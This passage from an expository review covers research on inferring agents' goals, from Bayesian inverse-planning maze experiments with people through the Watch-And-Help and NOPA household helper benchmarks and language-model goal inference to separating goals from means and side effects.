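Two of the animations showed the same path, which went around the top of the wall and then turned towards B. When the wall was solid, participants gave A and B similar ratings until the agent had passed the wall, because the shortest way to either goal went around the top. When the wall had a gap, they gave B a significantly lower rating while the agent was still going around it. This is a *counterfactual* inference: if the agent had been heading for B, it would have used the gap.

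The path was the same in both animations, so the difference in ratings must come from a route the agent didn't take. The softmax rule accounts for this because it divides by a sum over every available action. For an agent heading for B, the gap adds a shorter route, which makes going around the wall less probable. The gap doesn't shorten the route to A, so it has little effect on the probability that an agent heading for A would go around.

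The experimenters had drawn the path for an agent heading for B all along, so the low ratings for B were wrong. They were still reasonable, since the agent had ignored the obvious short cut. When it turned towards B, participants quickly changed their answer. The changing-goal model does the same by inferring that the agent probably wanted A or C at first and then switched to B.

### Whether people use the whole path

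The correlations in Experiment 1 barely separate the changing-goal model from the latest-move heuristic. The two make similar predictions when an agent heads straight for its goal, as it does in many of the animations. Baker and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the tenth and eleventh steps of animations with a gap in the wall.

By the tenth step, the agent's latest moves fitted A and B equally well. When it had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they must have taken its earlier steps into account. The heuristic gave the two goals nearly equal ratings. At the eleventh step, some of these agents moved clearly towards B, and participants switched to B. The fixed-goal model still gave A the higher rating, and the subgoal model reproduced the switch only weakly. Only the changing-goal model matched people's ratings at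 both steps.

This comparison is better evidence than the overall correlations, which are high for a wide range of models. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier report of the first two experiments, gives a correlation of 0.96 in Experiment 1 even for a version of the changing-goal model that picked a goal at random on every step. Every version of that model tested scored at least 0.91.

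The fitted value of β depends on the model as well as on people's judgments. In Experiment 1, the fixed-goal model did best with β = 0.5, while the other models did best with 2 or 2.5. All the models were fitted to the same ratings, so the low value doesn't show that people thought the agents were careless. Under the fixed-goal model, every change of direction counts as an error, and frequent errors are likely only when β is low. The 2007 report describes people's inferences as a trade-off between explaining a detour as an unlikely mistake and explaining it as a change of goal.

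### Judging a finished path

In Experiment 2, participants watched the alien follow a path to its end and then said which goal it "had in mind" at an earlier point. This is closer to the kitchen example, in which the observer has seen the whole trajectory.

To answer such a question, the changing-goal model combines evidence from before and after the marked moment. In the fork example with γ = 0.25, the step up gives A a probability of 0.88. Once the observer also sees the step right, the probability that the agent wanted A at the first step falls to 0.67. The later step is only weak evidence about the earlier goal, because the agent may have changed goals in between.

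The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because they give the same answer for every point on a path. Participants' answers varied along the path and were close to those given in Experiment 1 by people who didn't know how the path would end. The 2007 report gives a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of ratings.

People therefore don't always assume that a single goal lies behind a finished trajectory. However, the task may have biased them toward changing goals, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Asking about the goal at a particular moment suggests that the answer could be different at another. The instructions may also have lowered β, because participants heard that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". Another possible reason is that judging an earlier goal is harder.

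### Inferring a stop on the way

A path can bend because the agent made a mistake or because it wanted to pass through a certain place. The 2005 paper by Baker and colleagues includes an early test of how people tell these two causes apart. Sixteen people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese four times, starting from a different place each time. In one condition, the mouse always took a fairly direct route. In the other, it first ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box, even when that was out of its way.

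Both conditions began with the same path, which went through the spot but was also a reasonable route to the cheese. After seeing it, participants in both conditions expected the mouse to run directly to the cheese from a new starting place. In the second condition, each further path made them more confident that the mouse would go through the spot first. People assumed the simpler goal, just reaching the cheese, until they had evidence against it.

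The 2005 model also offers an explanation for why infants were not surprised by a circle's needless jump if its earlier jumps had not cleared an obstacle either. Those jumps were not the shortest path, so the model infers that the circle's goal included passing through a particular point. Another jump is then about as likely as a straight path.

Experiment 3 of the 2009 study was a larger version of the mouse experiment. A small triangle marked the only visible goal. After watching an agent travel to it, participants saw two paths the agent might take from a new starting point, one direct and one through a possible subgoal, and rated which was more likely. Each condition had four trials, and the earlier paths stayed on the screen. The conditions differed in whether the agent's paths were direct, whether there was a wall, and how far the possible subgoal was from the final goal.

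Participants inferred a subgoal when the agent's paths bent for no visible reason, but not when the agent was going around a wall. They were more confident after longer detours, and even more confident when paths from several starting places went through the same square. The subgoal model explains both effects. If the agent had no subgoal, every extra step would be a mistake, and a long series of mistakes that always leads to the same square is very unlikely.

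The other models failed for different reasons. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct path. The changing-goal model could learn that the agent spent half its time heading for the subgoal and half heading for the triangle, but not that it always went to the subgoal first.

The changing-goal model best matched people's ratings in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen. To test this, they calculated how probable the agents' paths were under each model, without using the participants' ratings. In Experiment 1, the log probability was −641.9 for the changing-goal model and −651.6 for the subgoal model, where a number closer to zero is better. In Experiment 3, it was −294.3 for the changing-goal model and −236.5 for the subgoal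 model. In all three experiments, the model that best explained the paths also best matched people's ratings.

### How far the results reach

The correlations measure how well the models agree with people, not how often either is right. They are good evidence that people's judgements about agents in simple mazes are close to those of an observer who assumes the agent is approximately rational and applies Bayes' rule. Baker and colleagues say it is "not yet clear" whether their findings will generalise beyond these laboratory tasks. They suggest that mazes may be a favourable case, because humans may have evolved to move around, and to interpret the movements of others, in a nearly optimal way.

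The experimenters made the task much easier for participants, who knew that they were watching an agent with a goal and, in the first two experiments, could see every possible goal marked with a letter. In everyday settings such as a kitchen, the possible goals are not labeled. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that models of this kind generally assume a small, fixed set of goals. The computer solves a separate planning problem for each goal, and Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, accepts that this will not be possible in real settings with very many goals.

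Because the agent sees the whole maze, the models also leave out false beliefs. Baker's later models infer beliefs and goals together.

Other assumptions were part of the models but not of the instructions. Nobody told participants that a diagonal step costs 1.41, or that agents follow a softmax rule. Baker and colleagues think people bring similar assumptions with them, but say that future research should test this directly. Later studies suggest that some of the assumptions need changing:

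- The maze models treat all the marked goals as equally likely at the start. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) found that people consistently lean towards the easier of two goals.
- The parameter β describes random slips in choosing actions. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) found that models with only this kind of error matched people's judgements much less well when the agent's whole plan was mistaken.
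- When many different plans lead to the same goal, people's inferences can differ from those of standard inverse planning. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), a model that allowed for a bias related to how predictable a plan is matched people better.

Even in mazes, the results don't show how people infer goals. Baker describes two alternatives to inverse planning that would give similar results. Observers could imagine what they would do in the agent's place, or they could have learned from long experience how people with different goals tend to move. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need situations in which people behave one way but expect others to behave differently. Baker cites evidence that people overestimate how rational others are, which is hard to explain if observers only imagine what they would do themselves.

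Inference also becomes harder when an agent can pursue several goals at once. In the fixed-goal and changing-goal models, the agent pursues one destination at a time, and in the subgoal model it visits its destinations in order. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that a computer can find the most probable goal efficiently in all three models. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard if the agent may have any number of simultaneous goals, all of which can influence each action. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is an open question. The problem remains hard even if the observer sees only one action, but it becomes manageable if the number of simultaneous goals is small or if one explanation is far more probable than the rest.

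## Household tasks and the Watch-And-Help test

When an agent in a maze walks to square A and stops, the observer has little left to work out. The harder questions in the maze experiments were about an agent still on its way, or about what it had wanted earlier. In a household, the goal can stay unclear even after the agent has finished. The agent stops wherever it put down the last object, and the final state fits many goals. For example, a table with two plates, a fork and a wine glass fits eleven goals.

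### What changes when the goal is about objects

A maze goal specifies where the agent must be, while most household goals specify the state of objects that the agent has to find, carry and put down. The table compares the mazes of Baker and colleagues with the simulated homes in the Watch-And-Help test of Puig and colleagues.

| | Mazes | Watch-And-Help homes |
|---|---|---|
| A typical goal | AT(agent, A) | ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1 |
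| Candidate goals | Three, marked A, B and C | About 11,000, even if each goal belongs to one activity |
| Actions available at each step | At most 9 | 167 on average |
| What the agent can see | The whole maze | Objects in the same room, unless they are in a closed container |
| Where the agent stops | At its goal | Beside the last object it moved |

In a maze, almost every step gives evidence about the agent's goal, because it takes the agent closer to some goals than to others. In a home, an agent that walks to a kitchen cupboard may want anything inside it, in any number. The observer learns much more when the agent picks up a wine glass, but may not learn where the glass is going until the agent carries it there.

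The agent can also fetch objects in any order. Four objects allow 24 orders, and if the objects are close together, many of these take about the same number of steps. An observer has to allow for all of them, which affects the likelihoods. Suppose an agent fetches one object at a time in random order, and the observer is comparing two goals. The smaller goal is to put a plate and a glass on the table, and the larger goal adds a fork. The agent fetches the plate and then the glass. The probability of this is 1/2 under the smaller goal and 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, under the larger one. Although both goals require both objects, the evidence favours the smaller goal by three to one, because an agent that also wanted a fork would often have fetched it by now. If the agent then goes back for a fork, which it has no reason to do under the smaller goal, the odds shift sharply towards the larger goal.

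Agents in homes often have to search, too. If an agent opens three cupboards before it finds a wine glass, an observer that assumes the agent knows where everything is will count each wrong cupboard as evidence that the agent wants something else. A better observer keeps track of what the agent has seen. If the agent opens a cupboard, sees apples and closes the door, it probably doesn't want an apple, but if the cupboard is empty, the observer learns very little about what the agent is looking for.

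Planning separately for every candidate goal, as the maze models do, is too slow for household tasks. The planner in Watch-And-Help takes about 0.05 seconds to plan for one known goal, so planning for 11,000 goals would take about nine minutes, and the observer might have to repeat this after every step.

These difficulties come from the form of the goal rather than the household setting. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, study a grid world with keys scattered around it, where an agent has to collect one of several gems, some of them behind locked doors. In the version that *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* uses, there are three gems and each key works only once, so an agent that wastes a key can lock itself out permanently. The goal is a predicate about an object, has(gem), and the agent may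 need the same key for more than one gem. If it locks itself out, the end of its path doesn't show which gem it wanted. So this grid world has intermediate steps and uninformative endings, as a household does, though it has only three candidate goals. Conversely, one of the Watch-And-Help predicates is that the agent is sitting on the sofa, and inferring that goal alone would be much the same problem as inferring the goal of an agent in a maze.

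### The simulated homes and the agent in them

Puig and colleagues built VirtualHome-Social, a simulator with seven furnished apartments that extends the earlier VirtualHome. It can show a scene as images or as a graph of the objects, their states and the spatial relations between them. In one step, an agent can open or close a container, pick up or put down an object, or walk one metre. Two agents can act at the same time, and a person can control one of them by clicking on objects and choosing actions from a menu.

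A planner produces the demonstrations. For every object it hasn't seen, it stores a probability for each place the object might be, and at first all places are equally likely. At every step the planner does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities using what the agent can now see. An open, empty cabinet rules out that cabinet.
2. It picks one complete arrangement of the home that fits those probabilities.
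3. It decides which goal predicate to work on next. For this it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of subgoals in simulation and concentrates on the ones that turn out well.
4. It works backwards from that subgoal until it reaches an action the agent can take immediately.

The agent takes that one action, and the planner starts again. The agent's behaviour is reasonably efficient but not optimal. Puig and colleagues added a rule that the agent closes containers after using them, as people tend to.

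Eight people watched videos of the planner and of real people doing the same tasks, and rated how human the behaviour seemed on a five-point scale. The planner averaged 3.38 and the real people 3.72. The difference was not statistically significant, although a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. The raters commented that people didn't look in unlikely places, whereas the planner sometimes went through the rooms in an odd order. This may be partly because the planner assumes an unseen object could be anywhere.

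### The two stages

In the Watch stage, the helper sees the agent do a task once, from start to finish, and infers the goal. In the Help stage, the helper joins the agent in another apartment, where the objects are in different places, and they have 250 steps to achieve the same goal together. A helper that has only memorised the agent's routine is of no use in the new apartment.

The thirty predicates fall into five activities:

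| Activity | Number of predicates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a dinner table | 4 | ON(plate, dinnertable), ON(fork, dinnertable) |
| Putting groceries in the fridge | 7 | IN(pudding, fridge), IN(cupcake, fridge) |
| Preparing a meal | 8 | ON(coffeepot, dinnertable), ON(cupcake, dinnertable) |
| Washing dishes | 4 | IN(plate, dishwasher), IN(fork, dishwasher) |
| Reading a book with a snack | 7 | HOLD(agent, book), ON(cupcake, coffeetable) |

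Several objects appear under more than one activity, so an agent that picks up a cupcake may be about to put it in the fridge, serve it at dinner or eat it while reading.

Each goal has between two and eight predicates. Puig and colleagues made 1,011 training tasks, 5,303 extra demonstrations used only to train goal inference, and two test sets of 100 tasks each. None of the test goals appears in the training tasks. In the first test set, as in training, every goal belongs to a single activity. In the second, each goal combines two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes.

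### How well a network inferred the goals

The observer in the Watch stage is a neural network that learns from the training demonstrations which goals go with which sequences of states. It does no planning and never calculates the likelihood of an action.

A *Transformer*, a network that relates every item in its input to every other, processes the list of visible objects in each state. Averaging its output over the objects gives 128 numbers that summarise the state. An *LSTM*, a network that carries information forward as it reads a sequence, processes these summaries in order. Its outputs are averaged over time, and thirty classifiers, one for each predicate, use the average to predict how many times, if any, their predicate occurs in the goal.

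With one classifier per predicate, thirty classifiers can express any combination of predicates and counts, so there is no need to check every possible goal. But each classifier predicts its count separately. If it is unclear from the trajectory whether the agent is setting the table for one person or two, the network may predict different numbers of plates and forks.

Puig and colleagues scored the network by *precision*, the share of inferred predicates that are correct, and *recall*, the share of true goal predicates that the network finds.

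| What the network received | Test goals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of states | One activity | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| The last observation alone | One activity | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The agent's actions | One activity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nothing (chance level) | One activity | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| The sequence of states | Two activities | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Suppose the true goals in a set of demonstrations contain 100 predicates in total. At these rates, the network finds 96 of them and adds about 17 wrong ones when given the sequence of states. Given only the last observation, it finds 75 and adds about 20 wrong ones. Seeing the whole trajectory therefore cuts the number of missed predicates from 25 to 4, but makes little difference to the number of wrong ones.

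The network that saw only the final state mostly left out parts of the goal. One might expect it to add things instead, such as a fork that was on the table all along, because the final state fits many goals. One possible reason for the omissions is that the network receives only visible objects, and some relevant objects may be behind a closed fridge door at the end. It still did far better than chance because it had learnt from the training demonstrations which goals usually lead to a given final state (in Bayesian terms, a useful prior).

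The near-perfect score from actions shows how informative a clean record of actions can be, but also how tidy these demonstrations are. Each action includes its object, as in "grab plate 12". The planner takes its subgoals from the goal's own predicates, so the agent usually puts objects where the goal requires. An observer could come close to the right answer by counting what the agent put where. In the kitchen example, though, this method would wrongly include the bowl in the woman's goal.

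When goals combined two activities, the network found only 64 of every 100 true predicates and added about 30 wrong ones. Puig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted, or learnt the combinations in its training data too closely. The goals in the first test set were also new, but each belonged to a single activity, so a network could do well by recognising "setting the table" and then working out the details. That strategy fails when the agent also loads the dishwasher. *Inferring Other Agents' Goal in Collaborative Environments Using Graphs* (Werbke, 2024) replaced the Transformer with a network designed for graphs, which also overfitted even though it only had to name the activity.

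### What happened when the helper acted on its inference

In the Help stage, Puig and colleagues measured how often the pair reached the goal in time and how much the helper sped up the task. *Speedup* is the number of steps the agent needs alone, divided by the number it needs with help, minus 1. If help reduces a task from 100 steps to 80, the speedup is 0.25.

Watch-And-Help compared several kinds of helper. The best used the same kind of planner as the agent and received the true goal. A full planner was still useful when it had to rely on the goal inferred in the Watch stage, and so was a hybrid that used a learned rule to choose each subgoal and a planner to carry it out. A helper that had learnt to do both did no better than one that acted at random. It usually picked up a sensible object but failed to put it in the right place, so its poor result is weak evidence about goal inference.

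Puig and colleagues also gave a capable planner a random goal. This helper did harm, often undoing what the agent had just done. The two conflicted in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of episodes of putting away groceries or preparing a meal. In an example from their conference slides, the agent's goal is to have one glass and two forks on the table, while the helper's is to have a glass in the dishwasher, so each keeps moving the glass back. A helper that took random actions did less harm, and its effect did not differ significantly from having no helper. It even sped up some tasks by opening cupboards, which let the agent see inside.

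Help based on a partly wrong goal can also cause tasks to fail. On the goals that combined two activities, the agent succeeded in 95.4% of episodes when working alone. With a planning helper that relied on the inferred goal, the success rate fell to 88.6%, even though the average speedup was 21%.

Helpers affect what the agent believes as well as where things are. In one example from the slides, the agent is looking for wine, and the helper opens a cabinet, revealing a bottle. In another, the helper takes an apple from a cabinet, and the agent later goes back for it, falsely believing it is still there.

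### Trials with people

Puig and colleagues then let people take the agent's place, using 30 of the test tasks. Six people first did the tasks alone. They needed slightly fewer steps than the planner, but the difference was not significant. Twelve others did 90 trials with one of three helpers: the full planner, the hybrid, or the planner with a random goal. After each trial they rated how much the helper had known about their goal, how useful it had been, and how much they would trust it. The helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated agent, and the ratings agreed with the objective scores.

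The only significant difference was that people coped better than the simulated agent with the helper that had a random goal. In one trial, the helper was trying to put a wine glass in the dishwasher, but the goal required it on the dinner table. The simulated agent would have fought over the glass until time ran out. The person left it alone, put everything else on the table and then came back for the glass. An episode ends as soon as every goal predicate is true, so the helper had no chance to take the glass away again. People apparently worked out that the helper had a different goal and planned around it, which the simulated agent could not do.

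These trials tested how well the programs help people, but not whether they can infer a goal from a person's demonstration, because the planner still produced the demonstrations in the Watch stage.

### What the design makes easy

Every demonstration in Watch-And-Help ends in success, so an observer can safely reject any goal that the final state doesn't meet. But real people forget things, and if someone setting a table for two forgets a fork, this rule rejects the true goal.

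*HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises household tests that assume a competent person and a correct trajectory, including Watch-And-Help. Its test has 20,000 pairs of simulated trajectories, 12,000 of which include the kind of error that people with brain injuries or dementia make. In one example, a person making instant coffee adds sugar with a fork and never stirs the coffee. The most common error is leaving out a whole part of the task. An observer can't be sure that a part has been left out until the person declares the task finished, because the person could still come back to it.

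Learned programs and large language models both did badly at noticing these errors. The observers in *HelpMeOut* knew the name of the task, so they only had to detect mistakes, not infer the goal. Inferring a goal from a flawed trajectory must be harder, since the observer has to work out both the goal and the mistake.

The setup is also convenient because the same planner produced both the training and the test demonstrations. The network could learn that planner's habits, such as when it closes a cupboard, and rely on them in the test, whereas people's habits vary from person to person. Every training demonstration also came with its true goal, but nobody has thousands of recordings of real homes in which each action is reliably labeled with the person's goal.

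The network also received a symbolic description of each scene, so it didn't have to recognise a wine glass in an image, and the thirty predicates that could matter were fixed in advance. In studies that give language models household videos, the models have to recognise objects themselves.

### Revising the inference while helping

A helper that has settled on a goal in the Watch stage will keep pursuing it even while the agent is visibly undoing the helper's work. Puig and colleagues suggested that a better helper would treat such corrections as evidence about the goal. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) followed up with an online version of the test that has no Watch stage. The helper starts with no information about the goal, watches the agent in the same home and decides at each step whether and how to help.

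There are 661 possible goals across five types of task. The helper may be unsure which objects the agent needs, how many of each, and where they should go. This version is easier than the original in one respect, because both agents can see the whole home and neither has to search.

Planning for all 661 goals at every step would be slow, so the program, also called NOPA, plans for only 20 at a time. A neural network proposes these goals by comparing the current state with the first one, and a planner predicts the agent's next 15 steps for each goal. When the agent acts, the program discards every goal whose predicted plan doesn't include that action. It estimates the probability of a predicate as the share of remaining proposals that include it. When no proposals remain, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 more. The network receives only the first and current states because its training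 examples show an agent working alone, and a helper changes the sequence of states in between.

The helper then looks for a subgoal worth pursuing. It values each subgoal by multiplying the probability that the agent needs it by the number of steps the help would save, and subtracting the helper's own steps. It also subtracts a penalty for disturbing the home, which the following example leaves out. Suppose the agent would need 20 steps to get a plate to the table and the helper would need 5, a saving of 15. If the probability that the agent wants the plate there is 0.9, the value is 0.9 × 15 − 5 = 8.5, so the helper should fetch it. If the probability is only 0.3, the value is −0.5 and the helper should wait.

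Puig and colleagues describe an episode in which the agent is setting the kitchen table for three people:

- At step 2, the agent walks towards the dishwasher. The program drops goals that involve apples or salmon, which are nearby but not in the dishwasher. The helper does nothing yet.
- At step 8, the agent takes out a fork. The program now gives a high probability to setting a table for at least one person, and the helper sets off to get a plate.
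- At step 10, the agent heads for the kitchen table, which settles where the plate should go.
- As the agent fetches more, the program raises its estimate of the number of places until it reaches three.

In other episodes, the helper doesn't need to resolve the uncertainty. If the agent clearly needs two plates but could be taking them to either the kitchen table or the coffee table, the helper can hand them over. The helper can also correct itself. In one episode, it had picked up a fork when the agent put another fork on the table. The program inferred that the agent needed no more forks, so the helper put its fork back where it had found it.

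Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 episodes in two apartments that it had not seen in training. It produced a larger speedup than any other helper that had to infer the goal. A helper that knew the true goal achieved a 129% speedup, so the pair finished in less than half the time the agent needed alone. NOPA's speedup fell significantly when it relied on the network's proposals without checking them against predicted plans. Leaving unwanted objects lying around slowed the pair very little but caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

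These results may overstate how well NOPA would work with other agents, because it predicts the agent's behaviour using the same planner that controls the agent, which makes its model unusually accurate. A trial in which ten people took the agent's place partly addresses this concern, since NOPA did not do significantly worse with them and the helpers kept the same ranking. However, the comparison used only ten episodes, so it could have missed a moderate drop.

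### Later results with language models

More recent programs use language models to propose goals or to judge which goals fit the agent's actions. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the helping planner from NOPA but infers the goal differently. GPT-4o proposes goals and estimates how likely each of the agent's actions would be under each goal. The program then updates the goals' probabilities by Bayes' rule and drops any goal that falls below 10%. Over 20 episodes, the average speedup was 27.7%. When GPT-4o instead proposed 20 new goals at each step from the current state and action, the speedup was 6.8%. With a random goal, it was 6.3%, though the helper slowed the agent down in half of the episodes.

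The planner was the same each time, so the gain must come from the inference. But AutoToM carried its probabilities over from step to step, while GPT-4o on its own started afresh at each step. The comparison therefore shows the value of accumulating evidence in a Bayesian way. It doesn't show how well GPT-4o could have done with the whole history. The result for random goals also shows that a helper can save time with the wrong goal, so speedup is only an indirect sign of whether it inferred the right one.

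In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to produce several goals with probabilities in a single pass, which takes much less compute than AutoToM's repeated questioning. The training needs no labelled goals. It rewards a model for proposing goals that are plausible in themselves and make the observed actions likely. The plausibility condition keeps a model from earning reward with a goal that lists every object in the house, which would make almost any action look sensible.

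The experiments tested the method in the online household task and in a grid world where the agent wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours. The table lists the speedups. The general-purpose models ran without their slower reasoning modes because the helper has to respond in real time.

| Source of the helper's goals | Grid world | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals | 0.0% | −2.2% |
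| Small Qwen3 model before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Small Qwen3 model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |

A goal can be harder to infer in a grid world than in a household. Zhang and colleagues describe the household as the harder setting, with more possible goals, longer episodes and an agent that sees only part of the home. But the large general-purpose models were useful there and useless in the grid, where their answers changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked up a block. Background knowledge may explain some of the difference. Anyone who knows how people set tables can guess that forks go with plates, but a red block is as likely to go with a blue one as with a green one.

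When the trained model gave only its most likely goal instead of several, the household speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%, because the helper committed to one goal too early. These percentages are not comparable with those for AutoToM, which came from different episodes where even random goals gave a positive speedup.

In a trial where 12 people each did four household tasks, the trained model gave a speedup of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same small model without the training and 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant, but the standard errors were above six percentage points, so the trial could not have detected a small difference.

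## Telling goals from means and side effects

An observer that treats everything an agent changed as part of the agent's goal will often include too much. The woman in the kitchen moved a bowl as well as a plate. A helper that took both changes as her goal would put a bowl on the counter in the next kitchen for no reason. To avoid this, the observer has to work out what each change was for.

### Ends, means and side effects

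A *goal* is a condition the agent wants to be true. A *means* is a change the agent makes only because it helps reach the goal. A *side effect* is a change that the agent's actions cause but that the agent neither wants nor needs.

One action can have different kinds of effects. If the woman wants only the plate on the table, then freeing the plate by moving the bowl is a means to her goal. The bowl ending up on the counter is a side effect, since it had to go somewhere.

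We can identify side effects by asking whether the agent would still have taken the action if it had not led to that outcome. The woman would still have moved the bowl if it had ended up in the sink, so the bowl ending up on the counter was a side effect. She would not have moved it if the plate had stayed out of reach anyway, so freeing the plate was part of her plan.

To separate means from ends, we also have to ask whether she would still have wanted this if she could have had everything else without it. If the plate had been at the front of the shelf, a woman who wanted only the plate would have left the bowl alone, while one who also wanted the bowl on the counter would still have moved it.

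Philosophers similarly distinguish the effects a person intends from those the person merely foresees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. Ordinary moral judgement also depends on this distinction. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), someone raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. We blame the hand-raiser more if the goal was to hit the person than if it was to answer a question.

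### A model of what an agent intends

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to compute the answer to the counterfactual question. The model represents the agent's situation as an *influence diagram*, a graph that links the agent's decisions to the events they cause and to the value the agent places on those events. It finds the plan with the highest expected value, then deletes an outcome from the diagram and plans again. The agent intended that outcome if the best plan changes; otherwise, the outcome was a side effect.

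Their examples are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and someone can throw a switch to divert it:

- On the *side track*, the diverted trolley kills one man. If each life has a value of 1, throwing the switch gains 5 and loses 1. Without the man's death in the diagram, the agent would still throw the switch, so his death is a side effect. Without the five people, she would not, so she intends to save them.
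- On the *loop track*, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only if it hits a man on the loop. Without the collision, the agent has no reason to throw the switch, so she intends the trolley to hit him. She would still throw it if he survived, so she does not intend his death.
- On the *side-side track*, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley down an empty track before it reaches them. Throwing the first switch looks terrible by itself. It makes sense if the agent intends to throw the second one too, so the model has to consider her whole plan.

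The model sometimes has to delete several outcomes together. Suppose the woman in the kitchen needs the bowl out of the way and wants it on the counter. If either result disappeared, she would still move the bowl for the other, so deleting one at a time would make both look like side effects. Deleting both removes her reason to move it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore define an intention as the smallest set of outcomes whose removal changes the plan.

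The loop track also shows a weakness of the test, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. It seems too lenient to say that the agent intends the trolley to hit a man but does not intend to harm him. Warren Quinn, quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, accepted that in some such cases the agent arguably does not intend the harm, and he looked for a different account of why the act is wrong. An observer inferring goals has a milder version of the problem, because whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect depends on how finely the observer describes it. When the agent moved the bowl, getting it out from in front of the plate was a means, while putting it on the counter in particular was a side effect.

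The calculation requires the agent's values, which an observer usually doesn't know. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore give the observer a prior over what the agent might want. Their program draws a set of desires from the prior, works out the best plan for them, and keeps the draw only if the plan matches what the agent did. The intentions in the draws it keeps approximate the posterior over what the agent intended.

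They compared this model with the judgements of 100 people, who read about a man named Hank throwing a switch. The story had 11 versions, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. In every version, people were more likely to say that Hank acted to save those on the main track than that he acted to kill those on the side track, although the same action did both. Participants inferred an intention to kill most often when throwing the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when it sent the trolley towards the brother.

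The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's answers. It had five adjustable parameters, which is a lot for 11 versions of one story, but a version with three still reached 0.95. A man who wants to save five people and a man who wants to kill one would both throw the switch, so the action alone does not tell them apart. In the model, people rarely infer that he wanted to kill because they consider it unlikely from the start that anyone wants strangers dead.

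Intended outcomes are still too broad a category for a helper, because they include means as well as ends. A robot that learned every intended outcome in the kitchen example would learn to move bowls away from plates, which is useless when nothing is in front of them.

### The bowl and the plate, solved

The observer in the kitchen compares a smaller goal, ON(plate, table), with a larger one that adds ON(bowl, counter). The final state satisfies both goals, and which one the observer should infer depends on where the bowl was at the start.

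Suppose first that the bowl blocked the plate, and that the woman could have moved the bowl to any of four equally easy places: the counter, the sink, the stove or a chair. If she makes no mistakes, she moves the bowl first under either goal. The probability that she puts it on the counter is 1/4 under the smaller goal, because any of the four places will do, and 1 under the larger goal. Everything she does afterwards is equally likely under both, so the evidence favours the larger goal by four to one.

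This may be surprising, since most people would say she just wanted the plate. Only the prior can support their answer. If the observer thinks beforehand that she is nine times as likely to want the plate alone, the odds after watching are nine to four, and that goal has a posterior probability of 0.69. If the prior odds are only three to one, the larger goal is more probable.

The four-to-one ratio also depends on the places being equally easy to reach. If the counter is beside the shelf and the other places are across the room, an efficient woman will use the counter whichever goal she has, and the ratio falls to nearly one to one. If she walks past the sink and the stove to get to the counter, the ratio rises.

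Now suppose the bowl was off to one side. Moving it would be wasted effort under the smaller goal. In *The naïve utility calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that people assume from a young age that others act to maximize reward relative to cost. An observer who assumes this will look for a reward that made moving the bowl worth the effort.

Suppose a woman who wants only the plate moves the bowl pointlessly one time in twenty, and then puts it in one of the four places at random. The probability that she moves it to the counter is 1/20 × 1/4, or 1/80. If she has the larger goal, she can start with either object, so the probability is 1/2. The evidence now favours the larger goal by 40 to 1, enough to overcome the nine-to-one prior against it.

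Finally, suppose the bowl was on the counter from the start, out of her way, and she never touched it. The likelihoods are equal, as they were for the fork left on the table since lunch.

| Where the bowl started | Likelihood if she wants only the plate there | Likelihood if she also wants the bowl on the counter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the plate | 1/4 | 1 | 4 to 1 for the larger goal |
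| On the shelf, off to one side | 1/80 | 1/2 | 40 to 1 for the larger goal |
| Already on the counter | The same | The same | 1 to 1 |

The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on how careful the observer thinks the woman is. A careless woman often wastes effort, so one wasted action is weak evidence about her goal. Suppose each action costs 1 and her first choice is between taking the plate, if she can reach it, and moving the bowl to one of the four places. With the bowl to one side, the softmax rule gives a ratio for that choice of about 75 to 1 if β is 5, but only 4.7 to 1 if β is 2. With the bowl in front of the plate, the ratios are 3.9 to 1 and 2.8 to 1.

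### Why specific goals do well

The larger goal has a higher likelihood in the first case because it is more specific. If an agent can meet a goal in four equally easy ways, each way has a probability of 1/4 under that goal. If only one of those ways would meet a more specific goal, that way has a probability of 1 under the specific goal. So whichever way the agent chooses, some specific goal will have a higher likelihood than the general one.

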